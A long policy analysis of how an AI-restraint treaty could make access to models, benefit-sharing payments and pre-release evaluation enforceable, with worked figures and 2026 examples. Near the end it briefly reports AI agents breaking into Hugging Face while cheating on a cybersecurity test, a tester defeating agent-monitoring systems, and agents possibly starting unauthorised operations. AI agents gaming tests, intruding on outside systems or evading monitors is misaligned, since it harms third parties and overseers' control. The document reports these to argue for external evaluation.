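Counting approved organisations would have given the EU something firmer, provided the treaty said how to count them. Published membership figures for Project Glasswing differ fivefold. eWeek reported 200 members in June, while ECO still gave about 40 in September, perhaps from the April launch. A total of 200 members in 15 countries could also hide an uneven spread, with 186 in one country and one in each of the others. A recipient state should ask for its own number, such as 20 organisations that it chooses from agreed sectors like hospitals and power companies, and for a register that both governments sign.

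### Two clauses tested on the June case

Suppose the United States had promised a recipient state a release lag of at most 30 days, interruptions of at most 14 days, and equal treatment with American users. The table applies these three promises to the events of 2026.

| Clause | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of at most 30 days, Fable 5 | Available everywhere on 9 June | Not met |
| Lag of at most 30 days, Mythos 5 in the EU | ENISA had it by 10 September, about 93 days after US partners | Met, if the clause covers vetted use |
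| Interruption of at most 14 days, Fable 5 | Off from 12 June to 1 July, about 19 days | Met on 26 June |
| Interruption of at most 14 days, Mythos 5 for partners abroad | Still off on 30 June, after 18 days | Met on 26 June |
| Equal treatment, Fable 5 | Off for Americans and foreigners alike | Not met |

A clause is "met" when the recipient state could begin to suspend its duties. The June order meets the interruption clause but not the lag clause, at least for the product that most people used. The equal-treatment clause fails to register a default because a policy aimed at foreigners ended up applying to everybody. That clause would have been met for Mythos 5 only from 26 June, when American institutions got clearance and foreign ones did not.

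The recipient could easily have attributed the interruption to the government. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Washington could argue that Anthropic chose to disconnect everyone, but foreign users would have lost the model under the order anyway.

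Responsibility for ENISA's late start is harder to assign, because the two sides were arguing over terms. A developer could fairly say that the EU had demanded better terms than other customers got. The treaty could annex a standard access contract and stop counting the delay whenever the recipient declines an offer on the contract's terms.

The right to suspend would have lasted five days, from 26 June until Fable 5 came back. That is too short for a state to change its AI policy, and with a 90-day cure period, as in the chip example, the right would never have taken effect. For model access, the 14 days should serve as both tolerance band and cure period. The clause would mainly give officials a deadline for finishing their review.

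The 30-day limit also has to fit the American review process. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that an executive order of 2 June lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees. A review that holds a model back from everybody creates no lag. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June, it gave the model only to vetted partners after discussions with the government, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. If the treaty started the clock at general release, it would not count this head start. The clock should start on the first day that any outside customer, other than testers who only evaluate the model, uses it for its own work.

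### Whether a security exception swallows the clause

Trade treaties commonly let a party take any action it considers necessary to protect its essential security. Under such an exception, the United States could have excused the whole interruption. Its order cited national security authorities, and a recipient could hardly have shown that the reason was false. The letter is unpublished, and almost everything known about it is secondhand (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). One report attributed the order partly to fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

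An exception this broad would leave the clause with almost no effect. Governments that order a developer to cut off foreigners will nearly always cite security, so the clause would cover only cutoffs caused by technical failures or commercial decisions, and those rarely last two weeks.

The parties could write a narrower exception instead. It might require the provider state to give its reasons confidentially in writing to a small technical panel within seven days, and to restrict only the abilities that cause the concern. Based on public accounts, the June order would have failed both conditions. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it complied. The concern was about finding software flaws, but the order also stopped people from using Fable 5 to translate documents. The exception would also need a time limit, and a long one could still defeat the clause. If the limit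 were 30 days, a government that submitted its written reasons could have kept Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days without consequence.

Intelligence agencies may refuse to show a panel their evidence, sometimes for good reasons. The treaty should probably let a provider state cut access on security grounds without having to prove them, and let the recipient suspend some of its own duties, such as financial contributions or reporting, until access is restored. The provider could then keep its evidence secret, and the recipient would not have to prove bad faith. The recipient's training ceiling should stay in force throughout.

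### One model under two names

A provider state could keep a promise of access while withholding much of its value, as Anthropic's June release shows. If the treaty promised "the latest Claude model" within 30 days, Fable 5 would satisfy it on the first day, even though selected organisations were getting the same model under another name without its cybersecurity safeguards. A clause should refer to the underlying model and state which version the recipient's institutions may use and for which tasks.

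Fable 5 appears to perform almost as well as Mythos 5 on average, but not in biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to Opus 4.8, and that the rest performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Most biology and chemistry requests, however, went to Opus 4.8. If 40 of a country's 1,000 daily sessions came from a vaccine institute and all 40 switched, the national rate would be 4%, but the institute would have effectively no access to Fable 5.

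Developers can also tighten safeguards after delivering a model. To end the June dispute, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and warned that routine coding and debugging requests would trigger false alarms more often. Fable 5 returned under the same name but was somewhat less useful to programmers, a change that none of the metrics above would capture.

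A better metric is the rate at which the model completes an agreed set of tasks. Scientists from both states would write, say, 500 ordinary requests in fields such as vaccine design and network defence, and run them every quarter through an account in the recipient state. Anthropic tells users when a request falls back to another model, so fallbacks are easy to count. The provider state would object, with some justification, that a target for completed tasks could force it to remove protections against weapons research. The parties can avoid this by promising equal rules instead of a fixed completion rate. Ordinary users in both states would then face the same topic restrictions, and each state's qualified laboratories could apply for vetted use on the same terms.

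### Models that the developer keeps to itself

Release lag is measured from a model's first release, so it doesn't count the time a developer uses a model only internally. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, by the company's estimate, while outside biologists were still waiting for a vetted programme. A company that found its best model more valuable for internal research than for sale could delay selling it for years without any measured lag.

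A treaty could set the deadline for giving access to a model by counting from the date its developer first uses it for its own commercial work. The recipient cannot observe that date, but the provider state may know it. In June Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and a provider state that receives such notice could pass the date to an auditor. Some developers would respond by keeping models in testing indefinitely, so the clause should also have a fallback date, such as 12 months after training ends.

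### Usage limits

Having an account does not guarantee much use of a model. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June and to require additional credits after that, because it could not predict demand. The June order cut those 14 days to about four. When the model returned, subscribers could use it for up to half their weekly limit until 7 July, and then had to buy credits.

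These limits applied worldwide, but a developer short of chips could just as easily set them by region. A university in the recipient state would then have the same model at the same price but use up its weekly allowance within days. The clause should require that identical accounts get the same number of tokens per minute and per week in both states. (A *token* is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers charge by the token.) It should also cover priority at busy times, since the recipient's requests could otherwise wait longer even under equal limits.

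At launch, Fable 5 cost the same everywhere, at $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it writes. A university in a poor country could formally have equal access but be unable to afford it, so some recipients will want a set quantity free of charge.

### Promises counted in tokens

Suppose a provider state promises 100 billion input tokens and 20 billion output tokens a year. At Fable 5's launch prices, the input and output tokens are each worth $1 million, for a total of $2 million in the first year. The promise gets cheaper to keep as prices fall. Anthropic set the price of Mythos 5 at less than half that of Mythos Preview, introduced two months earlier, and described the new model as comparable or somewhat stronger. One company's pricing decision may not reflect a steady trend. The table assumes a slower decline, in which the price of a given ability halves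 every year.

| Years after signing | Value of the promised tokens | Tokens that $2 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | 120 billion |
| 1 | $1 million | 240 billion |
| 2 | $500,000 | 480 billion |
| 3 | $250,000 | 960 billion |

By the third year, the provider state meets its obligation at an eighth of the original price. The recipient still gets the same amount of text but, as with a fixed chip allocation, falls behind the provider's own firms, which will buy more as prices fall.

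Large totals can be misleading. In a country of ten million people, 20 billion output tokens a year comes to 2,000 per person, or roughly 1,500 words. Models like Fable 5 can also work for long periods on one task. A task that produced 5 million output tokens would cost $250, and the 20 billion tokens would cover at most 4,000 such tasks a year.

If the promise is in dollars instead, the same $2 million buys more tokens each year. But the developer sets the list prices, so a provider state could meet the obligation with credits at higher prices than any large customer pays. The safest obligation is the greater of a set number of tokens and the number that a set dollar amount buys at the lowest price similar domestic customers pay. The agreement should also name the model. According to eWeek, Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, so a provider state free to choose the model could immediately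 halve its bill by supplying the older Opus 4.8.

### Open weights

The cut-off in June would not have affected a foreign user who had a copy of the weights. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that firms may need open models they can own, because developers can suddenly withdraw a model after launching it. A recipient state could reach the same conclusion and ask for open weights in exchange for its restraint.

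The promise is easy to check because the treaty names a date on which the model file must be available to download. The developer can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it, so each recipient can confirm it has the correct file. Recipients can also put the same questions to the downloaded copy and the developer's API to check that the company has not released a weaker version.

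Releasing a model's weights fulfils the whole sharing obligation at once, which leaves no later breach over which the recipient could suspend its own commitments. To give the recipient continuing leverage, the treaty needs a release schedule, which might require the weights of each model within 12 months of its first sale. The provider state also loses leverage, since it can't take the weights back from a recipient that breaks the training ceiling. Because anyone can download the weights, states that accepted no restrictions get the same benefit, so access gives no state a reason to join. Hosting the weights would keep the benefit for members, but they would depend on whoever controls the data centre.

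Some recipients could not run the models they downloaded. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13 of them, or 25 at the more precise two bytes per weight. Twenty-five would exceed the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites. A promise of open weights for a large model is therefore of little use without a compute allocation. A provider state could also release the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use.

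### The danger of wide access

The main objection to all these promises is that they spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It also found that its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. A state that signs an agreement to restrict advanced AI seems to undermine it by requiring the leading powers to hand such models to thirty governments.

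One reply is that the added risk is often small because other models already have the same ability. Anthropic made this argument about the Amazon jailbreak, naming a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, among those that could find the same flaws. But its tests covered only that incident, and it also claims that Mythos 5 without safeguards can do things no other model can.

A stronger reply for the API and vetted tiers is that the developer keeps control. Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks, and it can close an abuser's account. External testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that would work across a wide range of requests and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Withholding these models also weakens defences abroad. Before the June order, foreign organisations in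 the health, power and water sectors were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Each country left out has to defend its hospitals with poorer tools, while attackers may still have better ones.

Once a model's weights are public, users can train the safeguards away, nobody can monitor what they do, and nobody can recall the file when a new danger comes to light. This objection to releasing weights seems right for models with abilities like those of Mythos 5, and a provider state should not promise to release their weights by a fixed date. It could promise to release the weights of models that score below an agreed threshold on tests of hacking and biological skills, or of older models once others with the same abilities are public. The recipient would then need a say in the tests, or at least a copy of the results, because otherwise the provider could avoid every release by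 declaring the model dangerous.

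## Benefit-sharing payments

A provider state that thinks its models are too dangerous to share can still send money. A promise to pay $50 million into an account at the recipient's central bank by 30 June each year, for example, would pass all five tests for a suspension trigger. The amount and date are explicit, the government makes the payment itself, and the recipient can check for it on its own bank statement. The metric is also close to the benefit, since the recipient can spend the money on whatever it needs. Nobody has to estimate anything, so the tolerance band could be almost zero.

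Few recipient states would accept a flat sum for long, though, because the technology they were giving up might multiply in value while their $50 million stayed the same. They would probably ask for a percentage instead, and the parties would then have to agree on the *payment base*, the amount from which the payment is calculated, such as revenue or profit. The figures for that base are in the accounts of companies in the provider state, which the recipient can't read. The parties would also have to decide what counts as a payment, because governments have claimed credit for loans, old aid and donated goods.

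### Four existing formulas

| Arrangement | Who pays | Formula | Binding? | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 82 | Coastal states with wells or mines on the seabed beyond 200 nautical miles | Nothing for five years, then 1% of production, rising to 7% | Yes | Apparently nothing |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement, Article 14 | Developed states | Half of what each state owes to the agreement's budget | Yes | Nothing yet |
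| World Health Organization (WHO) influenza framework | Companies that use WHO's flu laboratories | About $28 million a year in total | No | Over $200 million since 2012 |
| Cali Fund | Larger companies that use genetic data | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | No | $10,588 |

The two binding formulas have raised nothing, and one that binds no state has raised the most.

Article 82 came out of a bargain much like the one proposed for AI. Countries with wide continental shelves wanted rights over the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from shore, and other countries agreed in return for a share of the proceeds. Under the United Nations' *Continental Shelf*, a coastal state owes nothing for a site's first five years of production, then 1% of the value or volume produced in the sixth year. The rate rises by one point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth. The payment is based on gross production,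 so an operator can't reduce it by reporting higher costs.

Recipients would get less than the headline rate. A site that produced $1 billion a year for 20 years would yield $840 million in payments, or 4.2% of the total. Oil fields usually produce most in their early years, when the state pays nothing. If output started at $1 billion and fell by 10% a year, the payments would come to about 2.5% of the total. If an AI treaty copied this formula and treated each model as a site, recipients might get nothing, because developers often replace a model within two years. To avoid this, the payment schedule would have to start when the treaty takes effect.

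Apparently no state has yet paid under Article 82, more than 30 years after the Convention took effect, because hardly anyone has produced oil or gas commercially so far offshore. Canada's planned Bay du Nord oil field off Newfoundland may be the first case. The money would go through the International Seabed Authority, which would divide it by "equitable sharing criteria", so the article doesn't entitle any country to a set amount.

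The high-seas agreement, which covers marine life outside any country's waters, took effect on 17 January 2026. From that date, according to *BBNJ Treaty Enters into Force* (University of New South Wales, 2026), developed member states must pay a special fund 50% of their assessed contribution to the agreement's budget. The members have not adopted a budget, so the amounts owed are currently unknown. If the first budget were $10 million and a state's share of it 8%, that state would owe the fund $400,000. Because the members adopt the budget, the states that pay help to set the amount they owe.

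The fund has no board or bank account either. UNSW's *Financing the High Seas* (2026) reports that the last preparatory meeting, in spring 2026, set up a committee to design the fund but left the financial rules unsettled. The treaty's members first meet in January 2027, a year after the duty began. A suspension trigger written as "fails to pay 50% of its assessed contribution" would have been useless during that year.

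WHO's member states adopted the influenza framework in 2011. Companies that make flu vaccines, tests and drugs depend on virus samples from WHO's laboratory network, and under the framework WHO asks them for an annual *partnership contribution* to cover half of the network's running costs. WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, so the contribution totals $28 million a year. WHO divides this among the companies, partly according to their flu sales.

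Because this method sets the total first and then splits it, recipients lose nothing if one company understates its sales. The other companies pay more, so they have a reason to object. A provider state could likewise promise $700 million a year and divide the bill among its AI companies as it liked, and the recipient would never need to see their accounts. But inflation reduces the value of a fixed total. After more than a decade, WHO was still asking for $28 million, when matching inflation would have required about $40 million.

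### The Cali Fund and the choice of base

Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund in 2024 to collect money from companies that use *digital sequence information*, the genetic data of plants, animals and microbes in online databases. Under the terms quoted in Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI*, a company should contribute at an indicative rate of 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The sectors invited to pay include AI, according to El Espectador's *COP17*.

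Governments expected the global biodiversity fund to receive about $1 billion a year. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that the fund had received $10,588 from five small companies by 10 November 2026. The article also cites a London School of Economics study that counted 21,690 potential contributors and estimated their payments at $3.65 billion a year, or $929 million if companies took part unevenly.

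The payments are voluntary, which explains most of the gap. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI said in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. The decision invites governments to encourage payment, but a policy adviser at another organisation knew of no country that had passed or was debating a law to do so.

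Companies also object that the thresholds and rates apply to the whole business. A drug industry representative quoted in Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026) argued that this could be disproportionate, since not every medicine comes from digital genetic data. The objection is reasonable, but basing payments only on products that use such data would require tracing each product to the data behind it. This would often be impossible, because only 16% of the sequences in the main databases record their country of origin.

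An AI levy would face the same choice. Microsoft sells AI inside its office software, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a subscription pays for it. A levy on AI revenue would let each company decide how much of its revenue to count, while a levy on all revenue would also tax ordinary software such as spreadsheets. Taxing all revenue at a lower rate is probably better for a suspension trigger, because the recipient can find total revenue in a listed company's audited accounts.

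Letting companies choose between two bases also lowers their payments. At a 10% profit margin, 1% of profit equals 0.1% of revenue. Companies with higher margins pay less by choosing revenue, and those with lower margins pay less by choosing profit. Mediafax reports that the 15 largest drug companies earned about $161 billion in profit in 2025 and that analysts put their suggested contribution at $756 million. Since 1% of that profit would have been $1.6 billion, the analysts presumably applied the cheaper rate to most of the companies. A treaty that offers two bases should require companies to pay the higher of the two amounts.

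In October 2026 the Convention's members met in Armenia and failed to settle who should pay and how to calculate the contributions. They deferred the rules to 2028.

### The pandemic agreement

WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without finishing its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and would receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs, and possibly money. Under the agreement itself, participating manufacturers are to make about 20% of their output of these products available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, but the agreement contains no comparable number for cash.

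Negotiators missed their target of May 2026. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* lists revenue-linked contributions among the unresolved points. Developing countries want every user of the samples to register and sign an enforceable contract, arguing that they would otherwise hand over their data with no guarantee of getting anything back. Richer countries have resisted compulsory contracts and stress the need for speed. Members recommitted on 13 November 2026 to finishing the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

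The delay lets developing countries negotiate the payment formula before they commit to sharing the samples. The other states with a claim under the high-seas and seabed treaties agreed to the terms before anyone had settled how the money would reach them.

### Proposals for AI

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known formula for sharing AI profits. An AI company would promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The paper's illustrative scale works like income tax brackets, with thresholds set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would give nothing on profits below 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

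If gross world product is about $120 trillion, donations begin once annual profit reaches $120 billion. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, nearly all of it from the 20% bracket. The idea is attractive because the promise costs a company little when it is made, since few companies expect to earn that much and none knows which one will.

The formula has two serious weaknesses for a recipient state. A company makes the promise, so the provider state would not be in default if the company broke it. The recipient also gives up its AI programme immediately but is paid only if somebody earns a fortune from AI, which an agreement to halt advanced AI makes less likely. In addition, profits large enough to reach the lowest bracket are no longer a sign of a windfall. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and would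 owe roughly $120 million under the scale.

Later proposals are less exact. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme with three pillars, which are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues include cash transfers and a global AI development fund among their options. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues ask the G7 for "targeted investments" in poorer countries but give no amount, rate or date.

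The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer other governments, in exchange for restraint, either fixed sums or a percentage of the profits of an index of AI-driven companies. An index would suit a suspension trigger fairly well because listed companies publish their profits, but it would exclude developers without listed shares.

The essay also warns that a state far enough ahead in AI might be able to break its promises with almost no consequences. If that is right, a recipient should worry most about the payments due last. Windfall brackets and rates that climb over time put most of the money at the end, when a threat to suspend may no longer matter to the provider state. Larger payments in the early years would be safer, even if the total were smaller.

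### A 1% levy on OpenAI

The size of a benefit-sharing payment depends heavily on the base used to calculate it, as OpenAI's reported revenue shows. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (Business Times, August 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August. Less than seven weeks later, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. Nobody has audited either number.

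| Formula | Payment per year |
|---|---|
| 1% of annualised revenue, mid-August figure | $400 million |
| 1% of annualised revenue, late-September figure | $700 million |
| 0.1% of revenue (Cali Fund rate), late-September figure | $70 million |
| 1% of profit, if the company makes a loss | $0 |
| Windfall Clause scale | $0 |

The Windfall Clause would yield nothing even if every dollar of the $70 billion were profit, because that is only about 0.06% of gross world product.

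The two revenue figures may not measure the same thing. A *run rate* is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, while *recurring revenue* usually counts only subscriptions and similar contracts. Neither is a company's actual revenue for the year. If a company's monthly revenue rose evenly from $2 billion in January to $6 billion in December, its December run rate would be $72 billion, but its revenue for the year would be $48 billion. A 1% levy would be $720 million on the run rate and $480 million on the year's revenue.

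Drafters should therefore use audited revenue for a completed financial year, with payment due perhaps six months after the year ends. This makes the payment accurate but late, and if a company's revenue triples every year, a levy on last year's revenue raises only a third as much as a levy on this year's. The parties could have the provider pay an estimate first and correct it after the audit. The UK's contributions to the EU research programme Horizon Europe are open to later correction in a somewhat similar way.

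Companies also have some choice in how they report revenue in audited accounts. When a cloud company sells $100 of access to a developer's model and keeps $20, the developer may be able to record either $100 or $80 as revenue, depending on the contract. The treaty would have to specify which method to use.

Even the larger payment looks small compared with what recipient states would give up. Split equally among 30 countries, $700 million would give each about $23 million, enough to buy about 750 H100s at the 2025 price. A levy on one company would not persuade many governments to abandon an AI industry, but a levy on the whole sector might.

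The provider state could avoid relying on company accounts by promising a share of its own GDP. A hundredth of one per cent of US GDP is about $3 billion a year, over four times the OpenAI levy, and official statisticians publish GDP figures every quarter. The payment would not track AI profits closely, since AI companies may grow faster than the economy, but the provider state would find it hard to hide or dispute the amount owed. A reasonable compromise is to promise the GDP share as a minimum and add a company levy on top. Suspension could then depend on payment of the minimum, which the recipient can calculate for itself.

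### Profits that move abroad

A multinational company can choose, within limits, where it reports its profits. If an AI developer has sales of $10 billion and costs of $6 billion, a 1% levy on its $4 billion profit would bring in $40 million. If the developer then transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pays that subsidiary $3.5 billion a year to use them, its profit in the provider state falls to $500 million and the levy falls to $5 million, although its business hasn't changed.

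Revenue is harder to move than profit, but a company can still book foreign sales through a foreign subsidiary. The treaty should use the worldwide accounts of the whole corporate group, which cancel out payments between its subsidiaries. This approach would still miss a group that moves its headquarters to a state outside the agreement, and a company that raises its profits by using its best model internally, which doesn't show up as AI sales.

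The provider state should also owe the money itself, for example an amount equal to 1% of its AI companies' revenue, so that it has to cover any shortfall in collection. If the treaty only requires it to "levy 1% on AI companies", it can pass the law, collect little and remain in compliance. The government would need a standing law that releases the money automatically, since a yearly vote in the legislature would expose recipients to the kind of funding gaps that delayed oil deliveries to North Korea.

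### Loans, old aid and credits

Loans are the easiest way to make a payment look larger than it is. The benefit of a low-interest loan is its *grant equivalent*, the amount lent minus the present value of the repayments. If a recipient borrows $100 million for ten years at 2%, paying interest each year and repaying the principal at the end, the grant equivalent is $23 million if it would otherwise have borrowed at 5%, $35 million at 7%, and $45 million at 9%.

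A loan's grant equivalent depends heavily on the assumed discount rate. The OECD's rules for official development aid use 9% for the poorest countries, but such a country may have been able to borrow from a development bank at 5% or less. The official figure would then be about twice the real benefit. An AI treaty could count only grants. If the parties also want to count loans, they should set the discount rate in the treaty and count only the grant equivalent.

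Estimates of the same climate finance can differ widely. In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD (2024), in *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013–2022*, counted $115.9 billion for 2022. The charity Oxfam valued that year's support at no more than $35 billion, after counting loans at their grant equivalent and discounting projects only partly related to climate. Donors met the target two years late by the OECD's count, but have never come close to it by Oxfam's.

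Relabelling existing aid is harder to catch than lending, because the recipient does receive the promised payment. Suppose a provider state has been giving a country $80 million a year in aid and promises $50 million more for accepting AI restrictions. It pays the $50 million on time but cuts its other aid to $40 million. The recipient now gets $90 million, only $10 million more than before, even though its bank statement shows the AI payment in full.

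The treaty could require total aid to be at least a baseline, such as the average of the three years before signing, plus the promised payment. In this example the total would have to reach $130 million. Aid should fall once a country has rebuilt after an earthquake, and this rule can wrongly treat that fall as a breach, so drafters should exclude emergency relief from both the baseline and the current total. They should probably also let a provider state reduce old programmes after several years' notice, since no government will promise to maintain every aid project forever.

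Article 82 allows payment in kind as well as in money, which does little harm with oil, because the recipient can sell it. AI companies would more likely offer credits for their own models, and customers usually can't resell those. If large customers get a 40% discount, $100 million of credits at list price is worth at most $60 million, and less if some expire unused. The simplest safeguard is to let the recipient choose between credits and cash, so that it accepts credits only when they are worth at least as much to it.

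### Money that stays in a fund

Companies can also transfer less than they pledge. Mediafax reports that at the start of the Armenian summit, companies had pledged $10,656 to the Cali Fund but transferred only $7,085. The amounts are tiny, but counting pledges would have overstated payments by half.

Money paid into a common fund may not reach the recipient states. For example, a provider state could pay $300 million into a fund for 30 recipients, and the fund's board could then spend two years arguing over its rules. The provider would have met its obligation, but the recipients would have received nothing. If the provider paid only $270 million, the recipients could point to a $30 million shortfall, but none could prove that the missing money was part of its own share.

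Both problems disappear if an annex gives each recipient a fixed share and the money counts as paid only when it reaches an account the recipient can draw on. Access matters as much as the deposit. North Korea spent months in 2007 trying to recover $25 million it owned but could not withdraw.

Donors have good reasons to prefer a fund with a board. Companies invited to pay into the Cali Fund want safeguards on how their money is used, and a government that sends cash directly to thirty treasuries will eventually face a scandal in one of them. The treaty could allow a fund but require its board to approve or reject each country's spending plan within six months and give written reasons. If the board missed the deadline, the country's share would go straight to its treasury. A country that never submitted a plan would not qualify for this automatic payment. A provider state could not use its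 votes on the board to hold back money that it had officially paid.

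## Participation in evaluating AI models

A provider state could promise a recipient state a part in evaluating AI models before release. Otherwise, even a recipient that has received funding has to rely on developers' claims about how dangerous their models are. It can't buy a model that isn't on sale yet, and the developer has an interest in calling the model safe. To measure hacking ability, for instance, evaluators place a model in a simulated computer network, tell it to steal a file, and count how often it succeeds over several hundred attempts.

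The recipient gave up training large models because it accepted that advanced AI is dangerous, and its own testers could check that claim by testing the models the provider state still allows. If a new model can break into hospital networks, a few weeks' warning gives the recipient time to fix the weaknesses in its own. The testers also bring home skills that a government without an AI industry would struggle to get any other way. When governments argue over which test results should stop a release, a state whose staff have run the tests can dispute the details.

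### What to count

| Element | A promise that the recipient state can check |
|---|---|
| Places | Two evaluators whom the recipient state chooses |
| Time | 20 working days with the model before its release |
| Version | The model that later goes on sale |
| Permissions | Tools, a copy with reduced safeguards, and the developer's own risk assessment |
| Reporting | A full report to the recipient's government before release and a public one within 60 days |

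Testing a model with tools matters because a model that can run code and browse the web can do things it can't do in a chat window. Evaluators need a version with reduced safeguards because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked, and somebody may later find a way around them. They can learn from the developer's risk assessment which tests the company ran and which it skipped.

The treaty has to set the number of places and the number of days separately. If it promised only a total of 40 *evaluator-days* (one evaluator-day is one person working for one day), a developer could invite 40 people for a single day, and they would spend most of it setting up their accounts.

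The number of days also limits what evaluators can find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 500 attempts, each attempt takes two hours, and the developer lets evaluators run ten at a time. Running day and night, they complete 120 attempts a day. They have a 51% chance of seeing the behaviour within three days and a 96% chance within 13. If the developer allowed only two attempts at a time, the same 13 days of testing would take 65, so the clause should specify usage limits as well as days.

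### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU were among the ten founding members of an international network of these institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, partly to see how small differences in method change the scores. Exercises in 2025 covered models' behaviour in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, and then *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

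Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 four months before the first joint exercise. Open models suit this work because every institute can run its own copy and compare results. A member such as Kenya gains useful methods from joint exercises, especially for languages that American developers test less. But it learns nothing about unreleased models, so a provider state could keep a promise of "a place in two joint exercises a year" without ever opening an unreleased model to testing.

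Testers find more weaknesses when developers give them deeper access. In 2025 OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests, details of how its safeguards worked, and the ability to switch individual safeguards off. OpenAI says the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. British access depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies, so the government could not cite a breach when the institute did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

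### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company and have much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge on 12 September. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

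Outside evaluators usually received only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on how well a company monitors its models, which an evaluator can't judge from the model alone.

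METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than developers had given in earlier evaluations. This was a large change from 2024, when METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch. The 2026 report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations of their own, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

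On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo has a team of six for four months. If all six work full time, that is roughly 520 evaluator-days, compared with 15 for METR's placement at Anthropic. Mowshowitz calls the assessors credible and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September. "Employee-level" is a standard rather than a rule, so the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether OpenAI has met it.

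Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. A recipient state can avoid this problem by choosing and paying its own evaluators.

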